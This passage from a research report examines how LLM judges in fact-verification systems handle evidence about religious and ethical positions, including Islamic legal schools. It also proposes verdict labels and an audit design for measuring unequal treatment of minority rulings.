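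Two other results fit the idea that judges are more likely to override evidence when they have firmly learned something different. Judges lost more accuracy when the swapped-in person was famous, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when the person was obscure. They lost less accuracy on questions whose answers change quickly. If the same pattern holds for religious law, a judge is more likely to override a manual on a well-known question about prayer than on a detail of Ibadi contract law that it rarely encountered in training.

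### Prompts and reasoning

Lee and colleagues tried several improved prompts on GPT-4o, but none eliminated the problem. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model still lost on SciQ.

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Rely only on the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reason before answering | 66.2 | 17.8 |
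| Reason several times, take the majority verdict | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Asking for reasoning improved verdicts on plausible swaps but worsened them on random ones. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict on a random swap into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o's reasoning drew on world knowledge instead of the reference.

Models trained to reason mostly did much better. With random swaps on SciQ, Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points and its reasoning version lost 13.8. Reasoning training helped the small Qwen-3-4B much less, since it lost 40.0 points with the training and 44.3 without. A verifier that uses one of today's strongest models as its judge probably has far less of this problem than GPT-4o did, but one that uses a small model to save money may not.

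Lee and colleagues didn't test fact verification, and they state that their findings don't establish the same failure there. A verifier's judge usually reads whole passages, which can explain and justify an answer in a way that a one-word reference can't.

### When a passage contradicts what a model has learned

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) took questions with more than one documented answer and identified which answer each of six models believed. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly.

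The effect of contradictions depended on the task. They hardly mattered when a model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. When models had to answer from the passage alone, all six did worse with contradicting passages. GPT-5.2 relied too much on memory in this task and had the largest drop, about 31 points between agreeing passages and implausible ones. But it relied too much on the passage when told to ignore it and answer from memory. Its accuracy then fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradicting one.

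Sun and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with human graders on 50 answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans and 0.90 between the humans. In their published example of a disagreement, the question is whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer is "Yes". The graded answer agreed but repeated the passage's advice to apply motor oil to the tooth. GPT-4o marked it incorrect partly because the advice was dangerous, so the example is not purely a case of the judge's beliefs overriding the evidence.

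The paper warns that the problem may be getting worse in newer judges, because GPT-5.2 did so badly when the evidence conflicted with its own beliefs. But GPT-5.2 was answering questions in those tests, not judging answers. GPT-5's results as a judge suggest the opposite.

Because judges could still copy text well when it conflicted with their own beliefs, a designer might ask the judge to quote the sentence that states the school's position before it gives a verdict. That may not be enough. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that recent judges often ruled against counter-evidence they had just listed.

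When newer models answer questions, they often make the opposite mistake and trust a document over what they already know. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) took questions that five models, including GPT-5.4, all reliably answered correctly, and added a document that argued for a wrong answer. On two of the three question sets, the models adopted the document's answer in most cases. They mostly resisted the documents in the third set, which were openly counterfactual. Only about a third of all responses pointed out the conflict. A model would therefore probably follow a fluent page from a legal manual over its own memory more often than not, and it would probably do the same with a fluent page that misreports the school.

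### What models lean towards on religion and ethics

Whether a judge would override a religious or ethical source depends partly on the judge's prior leanings. The models in Guan's village experiment, for instance, initially gave almost no credence to spirits.

Models often have strong leanings on moral and political questions. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested which side nine models chose on up to 107 contentious issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, such as school uniforms and the ethics of drone strikes. Without any arguments in the prompt, a model picked the same side at least 95% of the time in 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue.

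Arguments still usually changed the models' positions. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on taking down historic statues, but it favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against it. Llama 3.1 405B took a negative view of the Affordable Care Act, a US health law, in every trial with only critical arguments, but in just 6.7% of trials once the researchers added a single favourable one. On some issues, even one-sided arguments had no effect. Triedman and Shmatikov measured which side a model took, which is different from its verdict on what a document says.

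For Islamic law, the best data come from the 800 questions in *IslamicMMLU* that don't name a school. A model with no preference should choose each of the four schools' answers about 25% of the time. The researchers tested 26 models and corrected for the number of tests, since some skews would appear by chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5's answers remained significantly uneven, with a chi-squared value (a measure of distance from an even split) of 16.06. Gemini 3 Flash's answers were almost even, at 0.32.

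GPT-5.1 reportedly chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time. If that share is out of 800 answers, the model's chi-squared value would be at least 48, well above Opus 4.5's. Either the test used fewer answers or one of the numbers is wrong, so there may be more than one real skew.

An even split between schools is also no evidence that a model treats minority rulings fairly. In a sample question about whether a previously married woman may marry without a guardian, the Hanafi answer is that she may, and the other three answers all say, in slightly different words, that she may not. Suppose every question had three schools on one side, each school dissented equally often, and a model always sided with the majority, choosing equally among its three answers. The model would choose each school 3/4 × 1/3 = 25% of the time and look balanced, even though it rejected the minority ruling in every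 question.

Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, studied how 20 models advise people on changing religion. A simulated user had always belonged to one religion and now felt drawn to another. The 14 religious and non-religious groups gave 182 possible moves, and every model responded to each. GPT-5.4 rated the responses from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28.

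On average, the models favoured joining over leaving most clearly for Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism, and least clearly for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model encouraged leaving were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds that it encouraged joining were 67% lower. For atheists, also compared with Catholics, the odds were 103% higher for leaving and 17% lower for joining. Religion explained 30.2% of the variation in ratings, the model explained 14.8%, and differences between models in how they treated particular religions explained another 21.1%.

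Size doesn't explain this ranking, because Sikhs and Bahá'ís are small minorities in most countries. Israelsen and colleagues also decline to call the asymmetry bias, since religions differ in how much they require of members and how open they are to converts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user about the failed prophecies of Jehovah's Witnesses and what members can lose by leaving. That is a view about joining, and it doesn't imply that the model would misjudge what Witnesses teach about blood transfusions.

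Models may also leave religion out altogether. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models 150 everyday questions about matters such as grief, marriage and honesty. On average, only about 8% of answers contained any mention of a religion, religious practice or religious leader. In a survey of 1,125 Americans, people typically said an answer might "maybe" refer to religion.

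That 8% overstates how often models omit religion, because the researchers chose the 150 questions, out of 343, that had the largest mismatch with the survey. It also counts "about 13.8 billion years" as an omission when the question is how old the universe is. More importantly, omitting religion isn't the same as disbelieving it, so a model that never suggests prayer to a grieving user may still read a prayer manual accurately.

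### From facts to minority rulings

The case for expecting overrides on minority positions has three premises:

1. Judges override references that contradict what they learned about facts. Lee and colleagues showed this for most of their judges, but hardly at all for GPT-5.
2. Models lean to one side on some moral and religious questions. The tests of contentious issues and of conversion advice support this well, while the evidence on schools of Islamic law is weaker.
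3. A model's leaning on a ruling affects its verdict on who holds the ruling, even when the prompt contains the school's own text.

If all three premises are true, a judge may reject a well-documented claim about a minority position because the position conflicts with the judge's own beliefs. No published experiment appears to have tested the third premise directly by measuring whether judges override evidence about what a religious school or moral thinker holds.

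The nearest evidence comes from simpler questions about belief. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave 15 models statements such as "James believes that X", where X was true or false, and asked whether James believes X. The correct answer is always yes. When X was false, the models answered correctly 80.7% of the time, but only 54.4% of the time when the user was the believer, as in "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" Claims about a school resemble the statements about James, so the 80.7% figure is more relevant. The models are now old, but they still got about one in five wrong on a question that only requires reading.

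Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, traced models' errors on users' beliefs to checking whether a statement was true instead of whether the user believed it. Across ten open-weight models, accuracy on false beliefs averaged 48.3% for verbs such as "believe" and "think". It rose to 80.7% when the prompt forbade fact-checking and fell to 37.2% when the prompt required it. A verifier's prompt normally asks for a fact-check, which could encourage the judge to assess whether a school's ruling is right instead of whether the school holds it. A designer could tell the judge to decide only whether the passage shows that the school holds the ruling, not whether the ruling is right. However, these tests used plain facts and falsehoods, and the prompts contained no supporting documents.

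A judge with no opinion about a ruling can still go wrong if it has learned the school's position incorrectly. GPT-4o's errors in the test by Atif and colleagues suggest that models do have mistaken beliefs about schools. These are ordinary factual beliefs, so the experiments with swapped references apply to them more directly than to opinions about rulings.

### An experiment on rulings

A direct test would have to separate disagreement with a ruling from mistaken knowledge about a school. It could work like this:

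1. Ask the judge, without evidence and in several wordings, whether each ruling is right and whether the named school holds it. Keep the rulings on which its answers are consistent.
2. Show it a passage from the school's manual and a claim that attributes the ruling to the school. Use the genuine passage in half the trials. In the other half, use a copy in which an expert has reversed the ruling.
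3. Repeat the trials with invented schools that hold the same rulings. The judge can't have learned what an invented school teaches.
4. Include ordinary factual claims on which the judge is equally consistent, for comparison.

The researchers should ask the judge whether the passage supports the claim, not whether the claim is true, because a judge that recognises an altered manual would be right to answer that the claim is false. For ethics, they could use Kant's essay on lying to a murderer, and then attribute the same argument to an invented philosopher.

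Researchers should report the judge's error rate when the passage contradicts its belief, minus its error rate when the passage agrees. If the true rates were 10% and 5%, they would need about 435 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

If the judge makes extra errors only on real schools, it has probably learned wrong things about them, and better training data could help. If it also rejects clear statements of what an invented school holds, mainly when the ruling conflicts with its own beliefs, it is judging whether the ruling is right instead of whether the school holds it.

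## Verdict labels for claims that hold only within a position

A verifier that reads every page correctly still needs a suitable label for what it finds. FEVER, a 2018 dataset of claims based on Wikipedia, introduced the labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) calls this scheme standard, although several verifiers merge the last two labels.

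The three labels work well for "Shafi'is permit combining the noon and afternoon prayers because of rain" but badly for "Worshippers may combine the noon and afternoon prayers because of rain". The second claim is position-relative because it is correct within the Shafi'i school and incorrect within the other three Sunni schools. Labelling it "supported" assumes the Shafi'i ruling, and labelling it "refuted" assumes the ruling of the other schools. "Not enough information" is neutral but inaccurate, because the search may have returned a full account of every school's position. If a verifier responded to this label by searching again, the extra pages would not settle the claim.

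### AVeriTeC's fourth label

*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) introduces a dataset of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already investigated. It adds a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but misleading. For example, "Alice has never lost an election" would get this label if Alice has only ever run unopposed.

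AVeriTeC's guidelines also told annotators to label a claim "not enough evidence" when they found nothing to support it, unless what they found made the claim very unlikely. Many fact-checkers call such claims false. One claim was that India's government had announced an internet shutdown. The annotator found no announcement, but the government body's usual channels didn't publish in English, so the right label was "not enough evidence". "Shakira is Canadian" could be labelled refuted, because so much is known about her that a link to Canada would have turned up. By the same reasoning, a verifier could reject the claim that Kant encouraged lying, but it could not reject a claim about an Ibadi ruling just because it found no English page about it.

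The fourth label, "conflicting", was not designed for rulings that aren't attributed to anyone. Annotators discarded opinions such as "cannabis should be legalized" and kept statements about who holds a position, such as "Edward Heath opposed privatisation". The label fits some superseded rulings better. If a politician used to oppose subsidies but now supports them, the guidelines allow "conflicting" for a claim that doesn't mention the change. "Al-Shafi'i held X" could get the same label if he gave up X after moving to Egypt.

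To measure reliability, a second set of annotators relabelled 100 of the claims. Agreement on the verdicts was κ = 0.619, using a version of kappa that treats all four labels as equally likely by chance, which means the labels matched on about 71% of claims. Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for how common each label is, was 0.503. Only 6% to 8% of AVeriTeC's claims have the fourth label, conflicting evidence, so the 100 claims probably included about seven of them. Readers can therefore infer little from the overall agreement about how reliably people recognise conflicting evidence.

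The label was even harder for software to apply. Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a simple system that called a claim conflicting whenever one piece of evidence supported it and another refuted it. Even when the system used the annotators' own evidence, only 10% of the claims it called conflicting had that label in the dataset. It often classified evidence that only added context as a refutation. The same rule would probably mark the correct claim about Shafi'is as conflicting, because pages on the other schools look like refutations.

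### Disputed rulings and conflicting sources

A Shafi'i manual permits the combination, a Hanafi manual forbids it, and an encyclopedia reports both rulings. The jurists disagree about the ruling, but the sources are consistent about which school holds which view.

Evidence conflicts when sources disagree about what one school holds. The two fatwas from An-Najah National University, for example, disagree mildly about the Hanafi position. Hanafi manuals could settle that disagreement but not whether the Hanafis or the Shafi'is are right about rain, so the two disagreements need different labels.

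*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) suggests a useful test. Annotators read the search results for each of 458 queries and judged whether one person could plausibly agree with all the results. If so, they labelled differing results "complementary information", which an answer should combine. If not, and the topic was contested, they labelled them "conflicting opinions", and the answer should summarise the debate neutrally. One person can accept both "Shafi'is permit it" and "Hanafis forbid it", but not both "you may do it" and "you may not do it". The same pages can therefore be complementary information about what the schools hold and conflicting opinions about what to do.

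Models struggle with this distinction. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used 406 of the queries and all five categories that Cattan and colleagues defined, which also include outdated information and misinformation. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right category for 70.0% of queries. Eleven "decision models", which pick from fixed options without writing text, scored between 50.0% and 67.0%. One of them did much worse when the researchers replaced the single question with a series of yes/no questions. It labelled 89 of 102 sets of conflicting opinions as complementary, because it tended to answer yes when asked whether all the results could be correct. A verifier with this bias could present two incompatible rulings as if a worshipper could follow both.

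### Judges that take a side anyway

Adding a label helps only if judges use it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Haoran Xu measured how often judges return "supports" or "refutes" when the dataset's label neither affirms nor denies the claim. The test used 285 AVeriTeC claims, of which 150 were labelled conflicting and 35 lacked enough evidence. Judges received the evidence that human annotators had collected, so a failed search couldn't explain their errors.

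The prompt strongly favoured "conflicting". It listed four situations that call for the label, told judges not to reduce a mixed case to "refutes", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". Judges still took a side at these rates:

| Judge | Conflicting evidence | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of three, majority vote | 18.7% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% |
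| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% |

Xu calls the rates in the two columns comparable, which is fair for the panel and Mistral Small 4, but GPT-5.6 Terra's rates differ by about 21 points. The right-hand column is also imprecise because it covers only 35 claims. In a second test, on 250 claims paired with Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit, the single judges took a side on 24% to 38% of conflicting cases. Three of the four did so more often when evidence was insufficient. Some of the conflicts probably exist only because one sentence is outdated, and a judge would be right to follow the newer one.

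One AVeriTeC claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel's verdict was "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96. Raising the confidence threshold would not have caught this error, and it wouldn't have caught most of the others without also discarding many correct verdicts.

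The panel consisted of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. In 13 of its 27 errors with complete votes, two judges outvoted a third that had not taken a side. Letting any one vote for "conflicting" decide the verdict cut the error rate from 18.7% to 10.0%, but it also cut accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%.

Ordinary prompts would probably produce more errors. When the prompt only named the four labels and briefly explained each, the single judges took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. According to the paper's numbers, they also wrongly labeled fewer one-sided claims "conflicting", although one passage of the paper implies the opposite.

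Xu then tested whether the judges had noticed the conflict. In a new conversation that didn't mention verdicts, each judge saw the claim and evidence again and had to say whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, quoting a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. They reported a conflict in only 7.5% and 11.6%, respectively, of the one-sided cases they had judged correctly, so the question wasn't simply prompting them to see conflict everywhere. The other two judges failed a check that Xu had set in advance, because they reported a conflict in little more than half of the cases they had themselves labelled conflicting. Even for the two judges that passed, the test shows only that they could recognise the conflict when asked, not that they had recognised it while choosing the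 verdict.

Three of the four judges did better when they had to list the evidence on each side before the verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate fell from 29.3% to 18.0%, but its false "conflicting" labels on one-sided claims rose from 9% to 20%. Most of its improvement came from using the "conflicting" label more often overall.

All these rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels being right. Two reviewers tried to check the labels by reading 20 of the claims and deciding which ones a verifier should leave unresolved. One chose three claims and the other chose two, with no overlap. They agreed on 15 of the 20 (75%), less than the 78% expected by chance, so kappa was −0.136. When they chose among all five possible answers, they agreed on 10 of the 20, with a kappa of 0.349. In a separate reading, 9 of the 20 claims had no definite meaning to check, for instance because they called something "unfair"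 without giving a standard. Xu never completed the larger review and reports no human-confirmed error rate. The hosting service also matters, since gpt-oss-120b returned different verdicts on 22% of claims when a second service ran it with the same prompt.

This evidence suggests that a judge may choose a side on a bare ruling even when the prompt offers a better label. A judge may also make the opposite error, since the panel called 17% of one-sided claims conflicting. None of the evidence directly measures how judges handle religious rulings.

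### A verdict in two parts

A single label has to describe both whether a report of a position is accurate and how widely people share the position. One remedy is to label the two separately. No experiment has tested the proposal below.

The verifier would first judge the attribution, using only evidence about the named school or thinker. The attribution is correct, incorrect or not established, or the claim names nobody. The verifier would then describe the status of the position among a published list of schools:

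| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Agreed | Every school on the list holds the position. |
| Disputed between schools | Schools on the list hold incompatible positions. |
| Minority within a school | Some of a school's jurists hold it against the school's main position. |
| Outside the source's coverage | The knowledge source contains too little about the listed schools to tell. |

A position can have more than one status. If some Hanafi scholars permit combining the noon and afternoon prayers in rain, their view is both a minority view within their school and disputed between schools. In the examples below, the list is the four Sunni schools or, for the Kant example, the main ethical theories.

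| Claim | Attribution | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shafi'is permit combining the noon and afternoon prayers in rain. | Correct | Disputed between schools |
| The Hanafi school permits it. | Incorrect | Disputed between schools |
| Worshippers may combine these prayers in rain. | Names nobody | Disputed between schools |
| Kant held that one must not lie even to a murderer. | Correct | Disputed between schools, and probably a minority view among Kantians |
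| One must not lie even to a murderer. | Names nobody | The same |
| The Shafi'i school requires four witnesses to a marriage. | Incorrect | None, as no listed school holds it |

The ruling on witnesses is invented, and Shafi'i manuals contradict it by requiring two. A verifier with no Shafi'i manual would have to answer "not established" and "outside the source's coverage", as it would for a genuine ruling that it couldn't find. It could do better by adapting AVeriTeC's guidelines for rumours about official announcements. An annotator checking whether India's central bank had banned a banknote found out where the bank publishes its announcements and then looked there. A verifier could likewise find the chapter on marriage in a Shafi'i manual and check its list of conditions.

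Only the attribution should affect an answer's score, because a report of a minority ruling can be just as accurate as a report of a majority one. Merging the attribution with the verdict on wider agreement would bring back the original problem. Under AVeriTeC's rules for claims with several parts, one supported part and one part without enough evidence make the whole claim "not enough evidence", so a correct attribution would lose its credit whenever the verifier couldn't establish how many other schools agree.

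### What others have proposed

The survey *Islamic Large Language Models* (Mouhoub, 2026) comes closest to this scheme. Mouhoub recommends that answers on Islamic law name the school and the source text, and state whether the view is a majority, minority or contemporary one. Among the survey's seven kinds of error, crediting an opinion to the wrong school is an attribution error, and presenting a contested opinion as consensus is a "madhhab" error. The two-part verdict separates the same mistakes. But "minority" is ambiguous unless the answer specifies whether it means a minority of schools, scholars or followers. Mouhoub also classes an "unsupported ruling" as a hallucination, which could include genuine rulings that the search missed. Mouhoub calls for benchmarks that distinguish false answers from valid minority opinions, but doesn't turn the survey's categories into verdict labels.

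*Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning* (ICML 2026) sorts failures into six categories, each pairing a concept from classical jurisprudence with a type of machine-learning failure. It also emphasises Islamic law's formal grades of certainty, which separate definitive from presumptive evidence. A school can regard its own ruling as only probable, but the two-part verdict has no place to record this. A third part could record the grade of certainty if the school's texts state it.

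*Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that jurists treat disagreement within reasonable bounds as normal and often productive. It warns that language models can confuse gaps in their training data with disagreement between jurists. A verifier that labels both "not enough information" makes a similar mistake, which is why "disputed between schools" and "outside the source's coverage" should be separate labels.

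Another approach lets a system decline to answer. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin worked on a 2025 competition in checking quotations from the Quran and hadith that required systems to label every passage. They combined seven sets of model outputs and withheld a label when the outputs disagreed too much. This makes sense for quotations, which are either accurate or not. Agreement between models is a weaker guide for rulings, since the models were trained on much the same web pages.

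General fact-checking systems also differ in how they handle disagreement. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses "inconclusive" for source texts that are ambiguous or conflicting, but only if the texts don't clearly favour one verdict. Given nine pages against a ruling and one for it, a judge might well find that the texts do clearly favour one. *Althea* (2026) retrieves a range of viewpoints on a claim and shows them to the user, but has no separate label for conflicting evidence. *Beyond True or False* (2025) breaks a complicated claim into aspects and collects the perspectives on each. This suits a claim such as "fasting is good for you", which mixes health, religious duty and personal experience, but for a single ruling the schools already provide the perspectives.

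Some human fact-checkers have given up short labels. *Show Me the Work* (2025), based on interviews with fact-checkers, reports that organisations such as Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy publish verdicts of a sentence or more, which can specify which parts of a claim are true. For a reader, the best verdict would be a sentence like "Correct for Shafi'is, but the other three Sunni schools disagree". Developers need labels they can count to compare or train models, so a verifier should probably produce both a sentence and a label.

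### Could the labels protect falsehoods?

A label such as "disputed between schools" could make a false claim look respectable. Jehovah's Witnesses teach that Jerusalem fell to the Babylonians in 607 BCE, but historians date its fall to 587 or 586 BCE. If a chatbot wrote "According to Jehovah's Witnesses, Jerusalem fell in 607 BCE", a verifier could mark the attribution correct and add a label that makes the date seem like a matter of religious opinion. Such a label is more dangerous on health claims, because someone who believes a religious fast cures diabetes may stop taking insulin.

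The answer is to reserve the status labels for rulings and moral or doctrinal positions, and to check factual claims for content as well as attribution. The verdict on the date would then be "attribution correct, date refuted". AVeriTeC's annotation guidelines already distinguish these two kinds of claim, treating "cannabis should be legalized" as an opinion and "legalization of cannabis has helped reduce opioid deaths" as a factual claim.

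Christians hold the resurrection of Jesus as a doctrine and also assert it as a historical event. A verifier can confirm that Christians believe it and can check claims about the age of the manuscripts. It would have to withhold judgment on the event itself or adopt a view on miracles that many of its users reject.

Bare claims give the verifier no school to check them against. If the answer names the school elsewhere, the verifier should restore the name before judging the claim. If the answer never names a school, the verifier can still report the status but should leave the claim out of the score. A chatbot could then avoid being checked by dropping school names, so developers should publish the share of rulings that name no school, and could ask the chatbot to rewrite those sentences with an attribution. The status also depends on which schools are on the list. For example, the Twelver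 Shi'i school permits combining the noon and afternoon prayers on an ordinary day, without rain or travel, so adding it to the list changes the status of a claim about that practice. Publishing the list at least lets readers see which schools were included.

The most serious objection to these labels is that annotators may not agree on them, since adding labels usually creates more ways to disagree. The two reviewers in Xu's check did not agree on a single case of conflict, and *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) notes that fact-checkers have no common way of categorising truthfulness.

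Annotators may still agree fairly easily on attribution, since they only have to compare a claim with a passage from a manual. Status is harder to agree on because it requires knowledge of several schools. Such comparisons are also difficult for models. In *IslamicMMLU*, the best accuracy on questions comparing schools was 76.7%, the lowest for any type of question on Islamic law. Models in that test also sometimes gave another school's ruling when the question named a school, so automatic attribution labels would need checking too.

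In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), annotators often disagreed on how true a health claim was, but gave similar reasons and accepted each other's explanations as valid. Much of their disagreement was about where to draw lines on a scale of truthfulness. The two-part verdict has no such scale, so it may avoid some of this disagreement, although annotators could still differ on how many dissenting jurists make a minority view worth reporting.

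A trial could settle the question fairly cheaply. Annotators trained in different schools would label the same claims separately and write a sentence explaining each label. Researchers would then report agreement for each part and each label, which AVeriTeC's overall kappa doesn't provide. They should choose claims so that every label is well represented, because a random sample would need about 700 claims to include 50 examples of a label that applies to 7% of them.

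## How to measure unequal treatment of majority and minority positions

A verifier that rejects a correct Shafi'i ruling might reject correct Hanafi rulings just as often. One wrong verdict therefore doesn't show unequal treatment, and an auditor has to compare error rates. The differential unsupported rate, D, is

D = U(minority) − U(majority)

where U is the share of correctly stated positions that the verifier labels "unsupported" or "refuted". If it gives these labels to 80 of 200 minority positions and 50 of 200 majority ones, D is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

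Some verifiers also use the labels "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence". When an attributed claim is correct, both count as unsupported here, because the verifier should have supported the claim. Auditors should still publish the results for each label separately, since a wrong "refuted" is a worse error than a wrong "not enough information".

### What has to be equal

D measures unequal treatment only if the two groups of claims differ in nothing but how many people hold the position.

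It matters most that the claims in an audit state each school's position correctly. Suppose a verifier rejects every incorrect claim and a quarter of correct ones, regardless of school. If 10% of the minority claims misstate the school's position and only 2% of the majority claims do, the auditor will measure a 6-point gap in rejection rates even though the verifier treats both schools equally. Such mistakes are more likely for small schools because fewer experts are available to catch them.

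Claims in the two groups should also match in wording, length and specificity, since the evidence has to confirm every condition in a claim. Permissions and prohibitions should be equally common in both groups, in case the judge handles "does not permit" less well than "permits".

The last requirement, equal fame, is the hardest to meet. A verifier could do badly on Ibadi rulings because few people hold them or because few English pages mention them, and both tend to be true of small schools. A two-by-two design separates these causes by including all four combinations of many or few adherents and many or few English pages. The percentages in this table are invented rates of "unsupported" verdicts.

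| | Majority position | Minority position |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | Hanafis say "amin" after the opening chapter of the Quran: 10% | Ibadis do not: 14% |
| Obscure | A Hanafi ruling on a detail of partnership contracts: 40% | A differing Ibadi ruling on the same detail: 44% |

Being a minority position adds 4 points in each row. But if 80% of the majority claims are well known and 80% of the minority claims are obscure, the overall rates are 16% for majority claims and 38% for minority claims, so D is 22 points. Obscurity accounts for 18 of those points. Ethics can help fill the cell for well-known minority positions, with examples such as Kant's view that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer.

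### How much obscurity matters

For ordinary facts, the gap between well-known and obscure subjects is large. When Braslavski and colleagues had GPT-5 write about rivers, natural disasters and cars in English, their version of FActScore rated 74% to 88% of the claims about the most-viewed subjects as supported, compared with 50% to 63% for the least-viewed. GPT-5 presumably made more mistakes about obscure subjects, so the scores don't show how much of the gap is the checker's fault. But some of the gap does depend on the checker. When the researchers added Wikipedia search results to the evidence for the same texts, the gap for rivers shrank from 24 points to 13, mostly because scores for famous rivers fell. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that retrievers do systematically worse on little-known subjects, so giving a checker access to a search engine doesn't remove the disadvantage.

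The closest precedent for matching on fame comes from a different task, naming the author of a quotation. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 7,964 quotations by Black and White men and women, and matched the authors on fame, measured by the number of Google results for their names. Accuracy rose with fame in all the models. Even after matching, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were about 10 points more accurate for White men than for any other group. Matching can therefore reveal a gap that fame doesn't explain. Matching by author is imperfect, though, because a little-known author can have one very famous line. An audit of religious law should match individual rulings rather than schools, since a well-known school also has obscure rulings.

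Measures of how well known a topic is can differ by language. Page views on English and Chinese Wikipedia correlated at 0.62 for the rivers that Braslavski and colleagues collected but only 0.16 for the disasters. A ruling that most Omani Ibadis know may likewise be little known to English readers.

The choice of measure also changes what D means. If an auditor matches rulings by how many English pages state them, both groups have roughly equal coverage, and D excludes any harm from small schools' sparse coverage online. If the auditor instead matches rulings by how familiar scholars say each one is within its own school, D includes that harm. An audit should ideally report both versions, because the first is better for testing whether a judge is biased and the second is closer to what an Ibadi user would experience.

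### Building the audit

1. State the population. The auditor decides whether "minority" means fewer adherents, scholars or schools, and keeps to that choice.
2. Draw rulings at random from the chapters of each school's own manuals, not from Wikipedia or a web search. The benchmark by Elmahjub and colleagues shows that working from such manuals is feasible.
3. Ask two experts in each school to check every ruling separately, before anyone runs the verifier. They confirm that the claim states the school's main position and mark the passage that establishes it. If they disagree, the auditor drops the claim.
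4. Pair each minority ruling with a majority ruling on the same question, using the same sentence pattern and the same level of fame.
5. Create fabricated attributions by exchanging the schools' names, and have the experts confirm that the results are false.
6. Run the verifier on all the claims in random order, at least twice. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, a judge that received exactly the same 293 requests a second time changed 20 of its verdicts.
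7. Publish wrongful rejections of correct attributions and wrongful acceptances of fabricated ones, separately for each group.

For the rain prayers, one pair produces four claims:

| Claim about combining the noon and afternoon prayers in rain | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The Shafi'i school permits it. | Supported |
| The Hanbali school does not permit it. | Supported |
| The Shafi'i school does not permit it. | Refuted |
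| The Hanbali school permits it. | Refuted |

A judge that attributes the majority position to every school would get both Shafi'i claims wrong, rejecting the first and accepting the third. One with no information about Shafi'is would more likely reject both.

Fabricated claims need to be plausible, because judges can unanimously accept a plausible falsehood. In a *JuryProbe* (2026) example, three judges with no reference text all accepted that the charity MusiCares had named Elton John its person of the year for 2013. The charity had actually named Bruce Springsteen, and all three judges rejected the claim once they had a trusted reference. Swapping the names of two schools creates the same kind of error.

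Publishing only D would hide some very bad verifiers. One that accepts every claim has a D of zero. Two verifiers can also share a D of 15 points for different reasons, as in these invented results:

| | Minority: rejected if correct | Minority: accepted if fabricated | Majority: rejected if correct | Majority: accepted if fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 40% | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| Verifier B | 40% | 20% | 25% | 5% |

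Suppose verifier A requires stronger evidence for minority positions than for majority ones, so it rejects more correct minority claims and accepts fewer fabricated ones. Verifier B is worse at telling correct claims from fabricated ones when they concern minority positions. Lowering A's evidence threshold for minority positions could help, but B needs better evidence or a better judge.

The trade-off between the two errors also appears in practice. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) added web search to a system that writes news articles on request, so that it would refuse to write about false claims. The system wrote far fewer articles based on false claims, but it also refused many requests based on true ones. The researchers suspect it treated a claim as false when five retrieved documents didn't clearly confirm it.

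### Finding the stage that causes the gap

If D is large, the auditor can change one stage at a time and measure it again.

| Stage | Comparison | Likely cause if the gap shrinks in the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The extractor's own claims, then expert-written claims that keep the school's name | The extractor loses attributions |
| Language | English queries, then queries in the language of the school's texts | English pages lack the ruling |
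| Retrieval | Passages from the search, then passages chosen by experts | The search misses or buries the evidence |
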